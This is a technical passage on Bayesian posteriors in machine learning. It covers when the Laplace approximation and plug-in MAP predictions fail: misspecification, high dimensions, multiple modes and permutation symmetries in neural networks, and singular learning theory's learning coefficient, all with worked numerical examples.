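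Ordinary weight decay also departs from the theorem, which assumes that the prior stays fixed as $N$ grows. Under a constant $\alpha$, the prior narrows at the same rate as the posterior, so its influence never vanishes. The Laplace approximation can still be accurate, but it is centred on the penalised optimum, which need not approach the maximum likelihood estimate.

### A posterior with the wrong width

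A model is misspecified if no parameter setting matches the true distribution. Under similar regularity conditions, the posterior still becomes Gaussian and concentrates around the setting with the best expected log score under the true distribution, but its width may not match the actual uncertainty of the estimate.

Let $C$ be the covariance of the per-example gradients at that best setting, and let $A$ be the expected Hessian there. With a fixed prior, the two relevant covariances are

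$$\text{posterior: }\ \frac1N A^{-1},\qquad\qquad \text{estimate over repeated datasets: }\ \frac1N A^{-1}CA^{-1}.$$

They agree when $C=A$, which holds for a well-specified model with negative log likelihood as its loss. In Grosse's temperature example, the model assumes that daily readings have a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If the true standard deviation is 10, the posterior for the mean is half as wide as it should be. A nominal 95% interval then contains the true mean only 67% of the time, and collecting more data does not improve this.

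An accurate Laplace approximation does not protect against this problem, because it reproduces any error in the posterior's width. Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, derive error bounds that remain valid under misspecification. Those bounds apply only to the distance between the posterior and its Gaussian approximation, so they do not guarantee that the posterior's intervals contain the truth at the stated rate.

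### How many examples per parameter

The theorem also keeps $d$ fixed as $N$ grows, so it cannot be used to judge whether 50,000 examples are enough for 1,000 parameters. Until recently, proofs that let $d$ grow required $N$ to be much larger than $d^3$. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, reduced the requirement to $N\gg d^2$, apart from factors that depend on the model. This result covers generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and estimating the probabilities of a finite set of outcomes.

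The gap between $d^3$ and $d^2$ comes from the cubic term. In units that make the curvature equal to one, a typical draw lies about $\sqrt{d/N}$ from the mode. The largest possible cubic term at that distance is of order $N(d/N)^{3/2}=\sqrt{d^3/N}$, but for most draws the term is at most of order $d/\sqrt N$ because they do not lie in the worst direction.

For a convex loss, the bound is explicit:

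$$\mathrm{TV}\le\frac{\delta_3\,d}{\sqrt{2N}}+3e^{-dr^2/9}.$$

Here $\delta_3$ measures how quickly the Hessian changes, relative to its size at the mode, within a radius $r\sqrt{d/N}$. The bound requires $r\ge6$ and $r\delta_3\sqrt{d/N}\le\frac12$. With 100 parameters, a million examples and $\delta_3=1$, the bound guarantees that the probability of any event under the Gaussian is within about 7 percentage points of its posterior probability. For logistic regression with Gaussian inputs, Katsevich shows that $\delta_3$ stays below a constant with high probability.

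The condition $N\gg d^2$ is necessary in general. The companion paper *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that, for a logistic regression model, the error is at least a constant times $d/\sqrt N$. Some models do not need the condition. For example, linear regression with Gaussian noise of known variance has an exactly quadratic log likelihood, so with a Gaussian prior the approximation is exact at any $N$.

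When $N$ is below $d^2$, the mode still provides information about the posterior. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) adds correction terms to the formula for the log evidence, using higher derivatives at the mode. With $L-1$ corrections, the remaining error is of order $d^{L+1}/N^L$. For 10,000 parameters and a million examples, this ratio is 100 with no corrections, 1 with one and 0.01 with two. The expansion can work arbitrarily close to the threshold where $N$ and $d$ are comparable, provided the derivatives stay bounded. Below that threshold, derivatives at the mode cannot describe the posterior because it generally no longer concentrates there.

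| Data relative to parameters | What the theory supports | Scale of $N$ for $d=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $N\gg d^2$ | Gaussian approximation to the posterior | well above $10^8$ |
| $d\ll N\lesssim d^2$ | Concentration near the mode, evidence with corrections | between $10^4$ and $10^8$ |
| $N\lesssim d$ | No general guarantee of concentration | $10^4$ or fewer |

By this count, most neural networks fall in the last row. A network with a million weights would need far more than $10^{12}$ training examples for the Gaussian approximation to hold, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

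Counting parameters may be too pessimistic when the prior is informative. Spokoiny (2022), in *Dimension free non-asymptotic bounds on the accuracy of high dimensional Laplace approximation*, replaces $d$ with an effective dimension. For weight decay, it becomes

$$d_{\mathrm{eff}}=\operatorname{tr}\big[A(A+\alpha I)^{-1}\big]=\sum_{i=1}^d\frac{a_i}{a_i+\alpha},$$

where the $a_i$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. A direction counts as nearly 1 if the data determine it and nearly 0 if the prior does. Under a fixed prior, $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ approaches $d$ as data accumulate. With a constant $\alpha$ it need not, because the prior tightens along with the likelihood.

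Suppose that 20 of a million directions have curvature 0.05, the rest have curvature $10^{-9}$, and $\alpha$ is 0.0005. Then $d_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 22. Spokoiny requires $d_{\mathrm{eff}}^3$, about 10,000, to be much smaller than $N$, and 50,000 examples barely satisfy this condition. *A unified theory of the high-dimensional Laplace approximation* (Katsevich and Spokoiny, 2025) gives a bound that involves the square of a similar effective dimension, and that square would be about 480 here. The bound also contains a measure of how far the log posterior departs from a quadratic. Choosing a definition that lowers the effective dimension tends to raise this measure, so the analyst has to balance the two.

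A low effective dimension does not by itself justify the Gaussian approximation for a network. Spokoiny's main results assume a concave log likelihood, which he considers unrealistic for deep networks. The approximation is also wide in flat directions, and the loss may rise steeply within that width even though its curvature at the mode is tiny.

Kasprzak and colleagues drop the concavity assumption and derive bounds that a user can compute from the data. But the bounds require a unique best parameter setting, and every setting outside a neighbourhood of it must fit worse by at least a fixed amount per example. Swapping two different hidden units in a network produces another setting with exactly the same fit, so this gap is zero and the bounds do not apply to the full weight space.

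They also bound the errors in the posterior mean and covariance, which can be large even when the total variation distance is small. For example, moving one millionth of a distribution's probability a distance of ten million changes every event's probability by at most one millionth but shifts the mean by 10.

### The error of a plug-in prediction

Let $q(\theta)$ again be the probability that setting $\theta$ gives to an outcome. The earlier expansion contained the distance from the mode to the posterior mean and the spread $V$ around the mode. In a regular model $V$ is close to $\Sigma$, and Katsevich gives a leading-order formula for the distance. Together they yield

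$$\mathbb E[q(\theta)\mid D]-q(\hat\theta)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma\,\nabla^2q(\hat\theta)\big)-\tfrac12\,\nabla q(\hat\theta)^\top\Sigma\,t,\qquad t_i=N\sum_{j,k}\frac{\partial^3J}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}\,\Sigma_{jk}.$$

If the posterior is symmetric around its mode, the lopsidedness term, which contains $t$, is zero and only the trace term remains. Since $\Sigma$ is of order $1/N$, both terms are of order $1/N$ when $d$ is fixed. But both sum over all directions, so they can be much larger when there are many parameters.

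In the coin example, when the parameter is the probability of heads, the prediction is linear, so the trace term is zero. After 300 heads in 400 tosses, the lopsidedness term is −0.00125, which moves the prediction from the mode's 0.75000 to 0.74875. The exact average is 0.74876. When the parameter is the log-odds, the two terms cancel, which explains why the log-odds mode gave exactly the posterior predictive.

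A random draw from the posterior is much less accurate, because its prediction differs from the average by about $\sqrt{\nabla q^\top\Sigma\,\nabla q}$, which is of order $1/\sqrt N$. For the same 400 tosses, this difference is 0.022, about 17 times the error of the mode. So in a regular model with plenty of data, evidence that training finds the mode would support plug-in prediction better than evidence that it samples the posterior.

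### Linear regression: the right mean and too little variance

Suppose the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise of known variance $\sigma_y^2$, and the weights have a Gaussian prior. The posterior is exactly $\mathcal N(\hat\theta,\Sigma)$, and for a new input vector $x_*$ the two predictions are

$$\text{plug-in: }\ \mathcal N\big(x_*^\top\hat\theta,\ \sigma_y^2\big),\qquad\qquad \text{average: }\ \mathcal N\big(x_*^\top\hat\theta,\ \sigma_y^2+x_*^\top\Sigma\,x_*\big).$$

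As with the temperature forecasts, the means agree but the plug-in variance omits the term for parameter uncertainty. Under a very broad prior, that term averages $\sigma_y^2\,d/N$ over the training inputs. With 100 weights and 1,000 examples, the plug-in standard deviation is typically too small by about 5%.

The variance that the plug-in prediction omits grows with the square of the distance from the data. For example, if a line through the origin is fitted to 25 training inputs, each at 1 or −1, with noise of standard deviation 1 and a broad prior, the slope has a posterior standard deviation of 0.2. At an input of 1, the correct predictive standard deviation is 1.02, so the plug-in value of 1 is nearly right. At an input of 20, the correct value is 4.1, and a nominal 95% plug-in interval contains the outcome with probability 0.37.

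For a neural network, Duffield and colleagues describe an approximation of the same form. It treats the output as linear in the weights near the mode, so the gradient $\nabla_\theta f_{\hat\theta}(x_*)$ replaces $x_*$ and the extra variance is $\nabla f^\top\Sigma\,\nabla f$. This requires one gradient per output and avoids sampling whole sets of weights, but it depends on the Gaussian being adequate.

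### Logistic regression: the right class and too much confidence

In two-class logistic regression, the log-odds are a linear function of the weights, so a Gaussian posterior makes them Gaussian as well. Suppose that for some input they have mean 4 and standard deviation 3. The plug-in prediction passes the mean through the logistic function $\operatorname{s}(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, while the average integrates over the whole distribution:

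$$\operatorname{s}(4)\approx0.98,\qquad\qquad \int \operatorname{s}(z)\,\mathcal N(z;4,3^2)\,dz\approx0.87 .$$

The logistic function is nearly flat above 4 but falls quickly below 2, so draws with higher log-odds barely raise the probability, while draws with lower log-odds reduce it a lot.

The trace formula gives only a rough answer here because a standard deviation of 3 is too wide for a quadratic to follow the logistic curve. The second derivative of the logistic function at 4 is −0.017, so the correction is $\frac12\times9\times(-0.017)=-0.077$ and the corrected probability is 0.905. A common closed-form approximation, $\operatorname{s}\big(4/\sqrt{1+9\pi/8}\big)$, gives 0.867, which is closer to the numerical value of 0.874. If a hundred times more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.3, the plug-in probability would be too high by less than 0.001.

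Both predictions again choose the same class, because the log-odds are symmetric around the mode's value. The plug-in prediction works well for choosing the class here, as it does for the mean in linear regression. A single draw is less reliable, since about 9% of draws have negative log-odds and would choose the other class. With three or more classes, or with a lopsided posterior, the average and the plug-in prediction can choose different classes.

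The plug-in prediction gives the less likely class a probability of 0.018, while the averaged prediction gives it 0.126, seven times as high. If that class is a disease and a clinic refers every patient whose risk exceeds 5%, only the averaged prediction leads to a referral. Plug-in predictions like this one also make a classifier poorly calibrated. If the model and the posterior are right, outcomes it gives a 98% probability happen about 87% of the time.

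More data reduces the absolute error of a plug-in probability, but for rare events even a small absolute error can exceed the probability being estimated. With a uniform prior and 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses, the plug-in probability of tails is zero and the posterior average is 1/1,002. This difference is small for one toss but large over the next 1,000 tosses, where the probability of at least one tail is almost exactly one half if we average over the posterior and still zero if we plug in the mode.

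Inputs far from the training data cause a different failure. In logistic regression without a constant term, doubling an input vector doubles both the mean and the standard deviation of the log-odds. As the input in the example above is scaled up, the plug-in probability tends to 1, but the probability averaged over the posterior tends to 0.91. This limit is the posterior probability that the log-odds are positive, and scaling the input does not reduce the uncertainty about which side of the boundary it lies on.

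## When one mode dominates the others

A Gaussian around the mode describes a single peak. If the posterior has several peaks, a plug-in prediction from the highest one leaves out the others. The resulting error depends on how much probability the other peaks hold and how much their predictions differ from those of the highest peak. Both effects are easier to see with a finite list of hypotheses, which have no width.

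### Three hypotheses and a vote

Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and for some new case the first predicts "no" and the other two predict "yes". The most probable hypothesis predicts "no", but the posterior probability of "yes" is 0.6. This example comes from Mitchell's textbook chapter on Bayesian learning, with the labels swapped.

Mitchell calls the rule that follows the weighted vote the Bayes optimal classifier. No other method with the same hypotheses and prior does better on average. Over many cases, its answers need not match those of any single hypothesis on the list.

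In this example, the mode's answer is wrong with probability 0.6 and the vote's answer with probability 0.4. The Gibbs algorithm draws one hypothesis from the posterior and uses its answer, which is wrong with probability $0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.4=0.48$. A single posterior draw does better than the mode here, but it did much worse for the coin after 400 tosses. Mitchell also reports that whenever the prior correctly describes how the true hypothesis arises, the Gibbs algorithm's expected error is at most twice that of the Bayes optimal classifier.

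If every hypothesis gives a definite answer, a hypothesis with more than half the posterior probability always determines the weighted majority answer. More than half may not be enough when the hypotheses give probabilities instead. Suppose a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.6 gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, and its only rival gives "yes" 0.10. The weighted average is 0.37, so full Bayesian inference favours "no" even though the more probable hypothesis favours "yes".

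### The cost of following the best single hypothesis

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, worked out how much error this shortcut produces over a sequence of predictions. Outcomes arrive one at a time, and before each one a forecaster assigns a probability to every possible outcome. The forecaster has a countable list of hypotheses with prior weights, and one of them, with prior weight $w$, is true. The error is the expected squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the true ones, summed over all possible outcomes and all time steps.

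The total is at most $\ln(1/w)$ for the Bayesian mixture, which averages over all the hypotheses, and at most $21/w$ for the forecast from the single most probable hypothesis. Poland and Hutter call the second method static MDL, after the minimum description length principle, which selects the hypothesis that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. That hypothesis is the MAP estimate when description lengths equal negative log probabilities.

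Both totals are finite, so both forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. But for a list of a million equally weighted hypotheses, the first bound is 13.8 and the second is 21 million. The second bound is exponentially larger, and Poland and Hutter show by example that it cannot be improved in general, except for the constant factor.

One example uses deterministic hypotheses. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses have equal prior weight, and the true one predicts an endless run of ones. Each of the other 999 predicts ones until it switches to zeros, and each switches at a different step. At every step until the last of them fails, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a zero. The mixture therefore assigns probability 1/1,000 to a zero at the first step, 1/999 at the second and so on, and its total squared error is only about 1.3.

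Poland and Hutter apply a variant called dynamic MDL to this sequence. It compares the best hypothesis for the data followed by a zero with the best hypothesis for the data followed by a one. Both have the same weight, so dynamic MDL forecasts one half for 999 steps and accumulates an error of 499.5. The ordinary plug-in forecast can do worse. If the prior even slightly favours hypotheses that switch earlier, the most probable remaining hypothesis is always the one that the next observation rules out, and the forecast assigns probability one to the wrong outcome 999 times in a row.

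The mixture does better because it adds up the weights of hypotheses that agree, while the mode uses only one hypothesis. An error by the mode may eliminate only that hypothesis, so the number of errors can approach the number of hypotheses. When the mixture gives most of its probability to a wrong outcome, the hypotheses that predicted it hold most of the posterior, and the next observation eliminates them all. The true hypothesis then at least doubles its share. If its share starts at one in a million, it can double only about 20 times, so the mixture can make only about 20 such errors.

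The gap also appears for coins. Suppose the true coin is fair and the list also contains $K$ biased coins, with probabilities of heads 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, each half as far from 0.5 as the one before. With equal prior weights, the total squared error of the plug-in forecast is at least $(K-4)/84$. A coin with probability of heads $0.5 + b$ remains a plausible choice for roughly $1/b^2$ tosses, and choosing it adds $b^2$ to the squared error on each toss, so each biased coin adds a similar amount to the total.

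Poland and Hutter consider the coin example tolerable in practice, because the error at time $n$ falls like $1/n$ for a very long time. In the deterministic example the error stays large for about $1/w$ steps, and they call this critical. They also cite conditions on the prior weights that guarantee the error falls quickly for independent, identically distributed data, so the exponential gap is a worst case.

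They describe training a regularised neural network and predicting with it alone as an approximation to static MDL. Their theorems apply only loosely to such training, because the proofs require a countable list of models that includes the true one, and a network's weights are continuous.

### The mass of a mode

For continuous parameters, the counterpart of a hypothesis's probability is the mass of a mode, meaning the probability of the whole basin around it. If a Gaussian describes each peak well, the integral that gave the Laplace formula for the evidence also gives the mass of mode $k$:

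$$m_k\approx p(\hat\theta_k\mid D)\;(2\pi)^{d/2}\det\!\big[N(A_k+\alpha I)\big]^{-1/2},$$

where $\hat\theta_k$ is the location of the mode and $A_k$ is the Hessian of the mean loss there. The first factor is the height of the peak. The determinant factor is the product of the peak's standard deviations along its $d$ principal directions, so mass is height times width in every direction.

Take two modes in 100 dimensions. The log density at mode A is 10 nats higher than at mode B, which makes A's peak about 22,000 times as high. Mode B is 1.2 times as wide in every direction. Then

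$$\ln\frac{m_B}{m_A}=-10+100\ln1.2\approx8.2,$$

so B holds about 3,760 times as much probability as A. MAP estimation nevertheless reports A.

B would match A's mass if it were only 10.5% wider in each direction. With a million parameters, being 0.001% wider in each direction would offset the same 10 nats. A change of coordinates alters a basin's height and width in opposite ways, so its probability stays the same even though its peak height changes.

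For small models, one can find all the modes and use them together. *Multi-modal Laplace-based sampling* (2026) draws samples from Gaussian approximations at the modes and reweights them to match the posterior. Its test cases include small Bayesian neural networks. The posterior has two modes when the network has two or four parameters, and eight when it has seven. The effective sample size, which estimates how many independent posterior draws the weighted samples are equivalent to, fell as the number of parameters grew.

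### How dominance grows with data

Since the posterior is proportional to $\exp\{-NJ(\theta)\}$, the log ratio of two peak heights is $N$ times the difference in penalised mean loss. At $N=1{,}000$, a gap of 0.01 nats per example adds up to 10 nats, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 if the modes are equally wide. In a regular model, the widths of both peaks shrink like $1/\sqrt N$, so their ratio approaches a constant while the ratio of the heights grows exponentially with $N$.

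The table gives A an advantage of 0.01 nats per example and again makes B 1.2 times as wide in each of 100 directions.

| $N$ | Height of A relative to B | Mode with more mass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | B, by 30 million to 1 |
| 1,000 | 22,000 | B, by 3,760 to 1 |
| 1,823 | 83 million | about equal |
| 3,000 | $1.1\times10^{13}$ | A, by 129,000 to 1 |

With enough data, the better-fitting mode dominates the posterior and MAP estimation selects the right basin. But at 1,000 examples, far more of the posterior mass lies in the basin that MAP estimation does not select.

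These odds use the gap in the observed data, which can differ a lot from the long-run average gap. Yang and Zhu (2018) studied this problem in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* to explain why Bayesian methods give implausibly high probabilities to particular evolutionary trees. They compared whole models, but the same calculation applies to two modes if we treat each basin as a model.

In one of their examples, a coin is fair and the two candidates give heads a probability of 0.42 and 0.6. The first is closer to the truth and gains an average of 0.0074 nats per toss over the second. Over 1,000 tosses, that average would give odds of about 1,700 to 1 in its favour. But the total gap has a standard deviation of about 11.5 nats, and in 14.8% of datasets the worse candidate receives more than 99% of the posterior. This probability stays above 1% until there are more than 11,000 tosses.

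If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally wrong and neither gains on average. Chance fluctuations in the log odds still grow like $\sqrt N$, and they push the posterior towards one candidate. After 1,000 tosses, the posterior probability of the first candidate lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. Just 506 heads in 1,000 tosses give odds of 130 to 1 in favour of 0.6.

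The plug-in prediction is then very close to the posterior average, since both give a probability of heads near 0.6, but the true probability is 0.5. When one mode dominates, the shortcut is accurate relative to full Bayesian inference, but both predictions can still be wrong. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) describes the same instability, in which the posterior is almost certain of one model on one dataset and of another on a slightly different dataset.

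Even when one candidate is clearly better, misspecification can slow the posterior's concentration on it. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) considers two candidate values for a coin's probability of heads, 0.2 and 0.8. If the true value is 0.6, the posterior concentrates on 0.8, but it needs considerably more data than if the true value were 0.8, because the average log-likelihood gap between the candidates is 0.28 nats per toss instead of 0.83.

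More data does not make one mode dominate another if both make the same predictions on every input in the data. Suppose one image classifier recognises cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, and every training photograph of a cow shows grass. If both assign the same probabilities to the training labels, each new photograph of this kind multiplies their likelihoods by the same factor. The ratio of the two modes' posterior masses therefore depends on the prior and the modes' widths, however large $N$ becomes. The classifiers disagree on a photograph of a cow on a beach, but a plug-in prediction from either one does not show this disagreement.

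### Copies of one function

Many of a neural network's modes give the same predictions, because they differ only in the order of the hidden units within a layer. Ten hidden units have $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ orderings, so a typical setting of their weights has that many copies. With two layers of ten units each, there are about $1.3\times10^{13}$ copies.

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) calls parameter settings "equioutput" if they give the same output on every input, and notes that such settings have equal posterior density if they have equal prior density. A weight-decay prior gives equal density to settings that differ only by a permutation of hidden units, because reordering the weights does not change their squared norm. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) shows the effect in a network with two hidden units, trained on linearly separable data. The main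 mode appears twice in its plot of the output weights from 10,000 checkpoints.

Each copy of a mode may hold less than a millionth of the posterior, so no single mode dominates in parameter space. This does not affect prediction, because if $K$ copies all give an outcome the same probability $q$, their average is also $q$, and any one copy can replace the rest. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) observes that copies are therefore not much of a problem for MAP estimation, but are a serious one for methods that try to approximate the whole posterior. It proposes fixing some of the weights at constant values, chosen so that only one ordering of the units remains.

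The difficulty is clearest for the posterior mean of the weights. Averaging a network over all the orderings of its hidden units gives every unit the same incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. The averaged network behaves like one with a single hidden unit, and it may predict badly even though every reordered copy predicts well. In this case the mode is a much better single setting of the weights than the mean.

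Methods that fit one Gaussian to the posterior can fail in a similar way. Variational inference approximates the posterior with the best-fitting member of a simple family of distributions. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) finds that a single-peaked approximation can lie between equivalent modes, where predictions are worse. Averaging the approximation over all the permutations prevented this and improved the predictions.

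Removing the copies may leave far fewer separate modes. *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) conjectures that approximate posteriors from different training runs are linearly connected once we account for permutations. If so, we could reorder the units of one network so that the straight line between it and another network stays in a region of low loss. Even if the conjecture holds, the networks at the two ends of such a line can give different answers on some inputs.

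*Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (Ryum and Kang, 2026) shows that good connections between parameters need not carry over to averaged predictions. Ryum and Kang trained ResNet20, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 at four widths, up to 32 times the standard one. Each run produced an independent Gaussian for every weight. They then moved in small steps from one run's distribution to another's, without reordering any units, and tested two predictors at each step. One used only the mean weights, and the other averaged the predictions of 128 networks drawn from the distribution.

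As the networks became wider, the loss rose less along the path for the mean weights but still rose a lot for the averaged predictions. At the largest width, the two predictors were almost equally accurate at the ends of the path, but halfway along, the averaged predictions lost most of the accuracy that the mean weights kept.

Ryum and Kang traced the rise in loss to a weaker signal. Halfway along the path, the mean weights in a typical hidden layer of the two widest networks produced an output whose squared size, relative to the input, was about a quarter of its value at the ends. One factor of two arose because each run's weights responded mainly to the part of the input that came from its own network, and the other arose from averaging two nearly orthogonal outputs. The random variation in the weights stayed about the same, so its squared size relative to the signal became four times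 as large. Reducing the standard deviations along the path, to half their original values at the midpoint, removed most of the rise in loss.

The midpoint here is an artificial distribution, not a posterior obtained by training. Still, the result shows that a low-loss path between two mean networks can't be used as evidence that the distributions around them make similar predictions.

### A test based on predictions

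To state precisely when one mode dominates, divide the posterior into basins. Let $m_k$ be the probability of basin $k$, and let $q_k(y\mid x)$ be the average probability that settings in that basin give to outcome $y$ for input $x$. Basin 1 contains the MAP estimate $\hat\theta$. Since the $m_k$ add up to one, the error of the plug-in prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$p(y\mid x,D)-p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)=\big[q_1(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x,\hat\theta)\big]+\sum_{k\ge2}m_k\big[q_k(y\mid x)-q_1(y\mid x)\big].$$

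The bracket before the sum is the error within a single basin, which the Gaussian approximation can estimate if it holds there. The sum is the contribution of the other basins. We can say that the MAP basin dominates at input $x$, to within a tolerance $\delta$, if

$$\sum_{k\ge2}m_k\,\mathrm{TV}\big(q_k(\cdot\mid x),\,q_1(\cdot\mid x)\big)\le\delta .$$

Leaving out the other basins then changes the probability of any event by at most $\delta$. The predicted class stays the same if its probability under $q_1$ exceeds that of every other class by more than $2\delta$. Copies of basin 1 add nothing to the sum, because their total variation distance from it is zero. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since disagreements in opposite directions can cancel.

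In the 100-dimensional example, the MAP basin A holds less than 0.03% of the probability. A still passes the test with $\delta=0.01$ if the probabilities that A and B give to any event differ by at most 0.01. If A and B confidently predict opposite classes, the sum is close to one and the plug-in prediction is wrong according to the full posterior. For the three discrete hypotheses, the sum is 0.6.

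Rare events need a stricter, relative version of the test. Suppose the MAP basin gives a disease a probability of 0.0001, while another basin with only 0.1% of the posterior gives it 0.5. The second basin adds only about 0.0005 to the averaged risk, which looks negligible, but it raises that risk to 0.0006, six times the plug-in value.

Checking whether the posterior settles on one parameter setting could give the wrong answer even with unlimited data. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) describes a case in which the posterior keeps moving towards more complex models without settling on any of them, yet the averaged prediction converges to the true distribution.

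For a large network, nobody can list the basins or calculate their masses. Training several networks from different random starts is a partial check, because disagreement on an input suggests that some of the $q_k$ differ there. Deep ensembles average the predictions of such networks with equal weights, but the masses $m_k$ may be far from equal, and how often training ends in a basin need not match that basin's posterior probability.

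## Degenerate minima: where the Gaussian assumption fails

The formula for the mass of a mode calculates the width of each peak from its curvature, but in a neural network the curvature is zero in many directions. For example, a ReLU hidden unit passes on a positive input and outputs zero for a negative one, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged. The likelihood is therefore flat along that path, however many training examples there are.

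A model is regular if it meets the identifiability and Fisher information conditions of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem at every parameter setting, and singular otherwise. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei et al., 2020) shows that ReLU networks are singular and that their Fisher information matrix is not invertible at any nontrivial setting of the weights. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed using algebraic geometry, describes how the posteriors of singular models behave as data accumulate.

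### Two crossing valleys

The smallest useful example is a regression with two parameters, $y=abx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. It is a linear network with two layers and one unit in each. Suppose that the inputs have mean square 1 and that the true product $ab$ is zero. The excess loss, meaning the expected loss above its minimum, is

$$K(a,b)=\tfrac12a^2b^2,\qquad \nabla^2K=\begin{pmatrix}b^2&2ab\\2ab&a^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det\nabla^2K=-3a^2b^2 .$$

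Every setting with $a=0$ or $b=0$ fits the data perfectly, so the minima form two lines that cross at the origin. The determinant of the Hessian is zero everywhere on both lines. The Laplace formula for the evidence divides by the square root of this determinant, so it gives an infinite answer.

A fixed Gaussian prior with variance 1 on each parameter removes the infinity but leaves a large error. The mode is now the origin, where the likelihood has no curvature at all, so the Laplace approximation simply returns the prior. Its typical slope $ab$ has a root mean square of 1, as if there were no data. With 10,000 examples, the root mean square under the actual posterior is about 0.009. (This figure and the later ones for the example use the expected loss, which leaves out sampling noise.)

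### Counting near-optimal settings

Curvature cannot measure the size of such a valley, so singular learning theory uses volume instead. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings whose excess loss is at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now a tolerance, not the learning rate. In a regular model, these settings fill a small ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so the volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{d/2}$.

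For the crossing valleys, restrict $a$ and $b$ to the square between −1 and 1 and write $s=\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. The condition is then $|ab|\le s$. In the positive quarter of the square, $b$ can take any value up to 1 if $a$ is below $s$, and any value up to $s/a$ otherwise. Adding the four quarters gives

$$V(\varepsilon)=4\Big[s+\int_s^1\frac sa\,da\Big]=4s\Big(1+\ln\frac1s\Big).$$

The volume therefore shrinks like $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times a logarithm. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives the general law for analytic losses:

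$$V(\varepsilon)\approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold in algebraic geometry, and the integer $m$ is its multiplicity. Here $\lambda=\frac12$ and $m=2$, whereas a regular model with $d=2$ parameters has $\lambda=d/2=1$ and $m=1$.

Algebra gives the same result. A theorem by Heisuke Hironaka guarantees coordinates in which the excess loss is locally a product of even powers $u_j^{2k_j}$. If the volume element in those coordinates contains the factors $|u_j|^{h_j}$, then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/(2k_j)$, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates that share this value at one point. The function $a^2b^2$ already has this form, with $k=1$ and $h=0$ for both parameters. Both therefore give $1/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Finding such coordinates for a large model is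 usually impractical. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes when the excess loss is a polynomial in two variables.

Away from the origin, the loss changes only in the direction across the valley, and $\lambda$ is half the number of such directions. The crossing at the origin adds only the logarithm. Other degeneracies lower $\lambda$ further. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example $a^2b^4$, for which $\lambda=\frac14$. It also points out that, when $m=1$, specifying the acceptable region takes $\lambda$ more bits each time an already small tolerance is halved.

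### The price of a parameter

The evidence averages $\exp\{-NK\}$ over the prior, apart from a factor for the best achievable fit. Only settings with an excess loss of order $1/N$ or less contribute much, so the average is roughly $V(1/N)$. Taking the negative logarithm gives Watanabe's formula for the free energy $F_N$, which is another name for the negative log evidence:

$$F_N=N L_N(\theta_0)+\lambda\log N-(m-1)\log\log N+O_p(1).$$

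Here $L_N$ is the mean unpenalised loss on the data, $\theta_0$ is a best parameter setting, and the last term stays bounded in probability. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) states the formula for independent samples from a distribution the model contains, with parameters in a bounded region. The table compares the crossing valleys with a regular model whose excess loss is $\frac12(a^2+b^2)$.

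| | Regular bowl | Crossing valleys |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the square within $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$ | 0.016% | 7.4% |
| Share of the square within $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ | 0.00016% | 1.1% |
| $\lambda$ and $m$ | 1 and 1 | ½ and 2 |
| Penalty at $N=10{,}000$, from $\lambda$ and $m$ | 9.2 nats | 2.4 nats |
| Same penalty by exact integration, standard Gaussian prior | 9.2 nats | 3.2 nats |

The formula omits a bounded term, so the exact penalty for the valleys is 0.8 nats higher than the formula gives. The exact penalty is still about a third of the regular penalty. The Laplace approximation at the origin returns the prior, so it gives no penalty.

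For a large network, the regular formula errs in the other direction. The Bayesian information criterion, used to choose between models, subtracts a penalty of $\frac d2\log N$ from the maximised log likelihood. For a million weights and 50,000 images, the penalty is 5.4 million nats, or 108 per image. Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3 nats per image, so the criterion prefers guessing to the network. Murfet and colleagues reject this argument against large networks because it applies the Laplace approximation to models that are not regular. With $\lambda$ in place of $d/2$, a large network can have high evidence.

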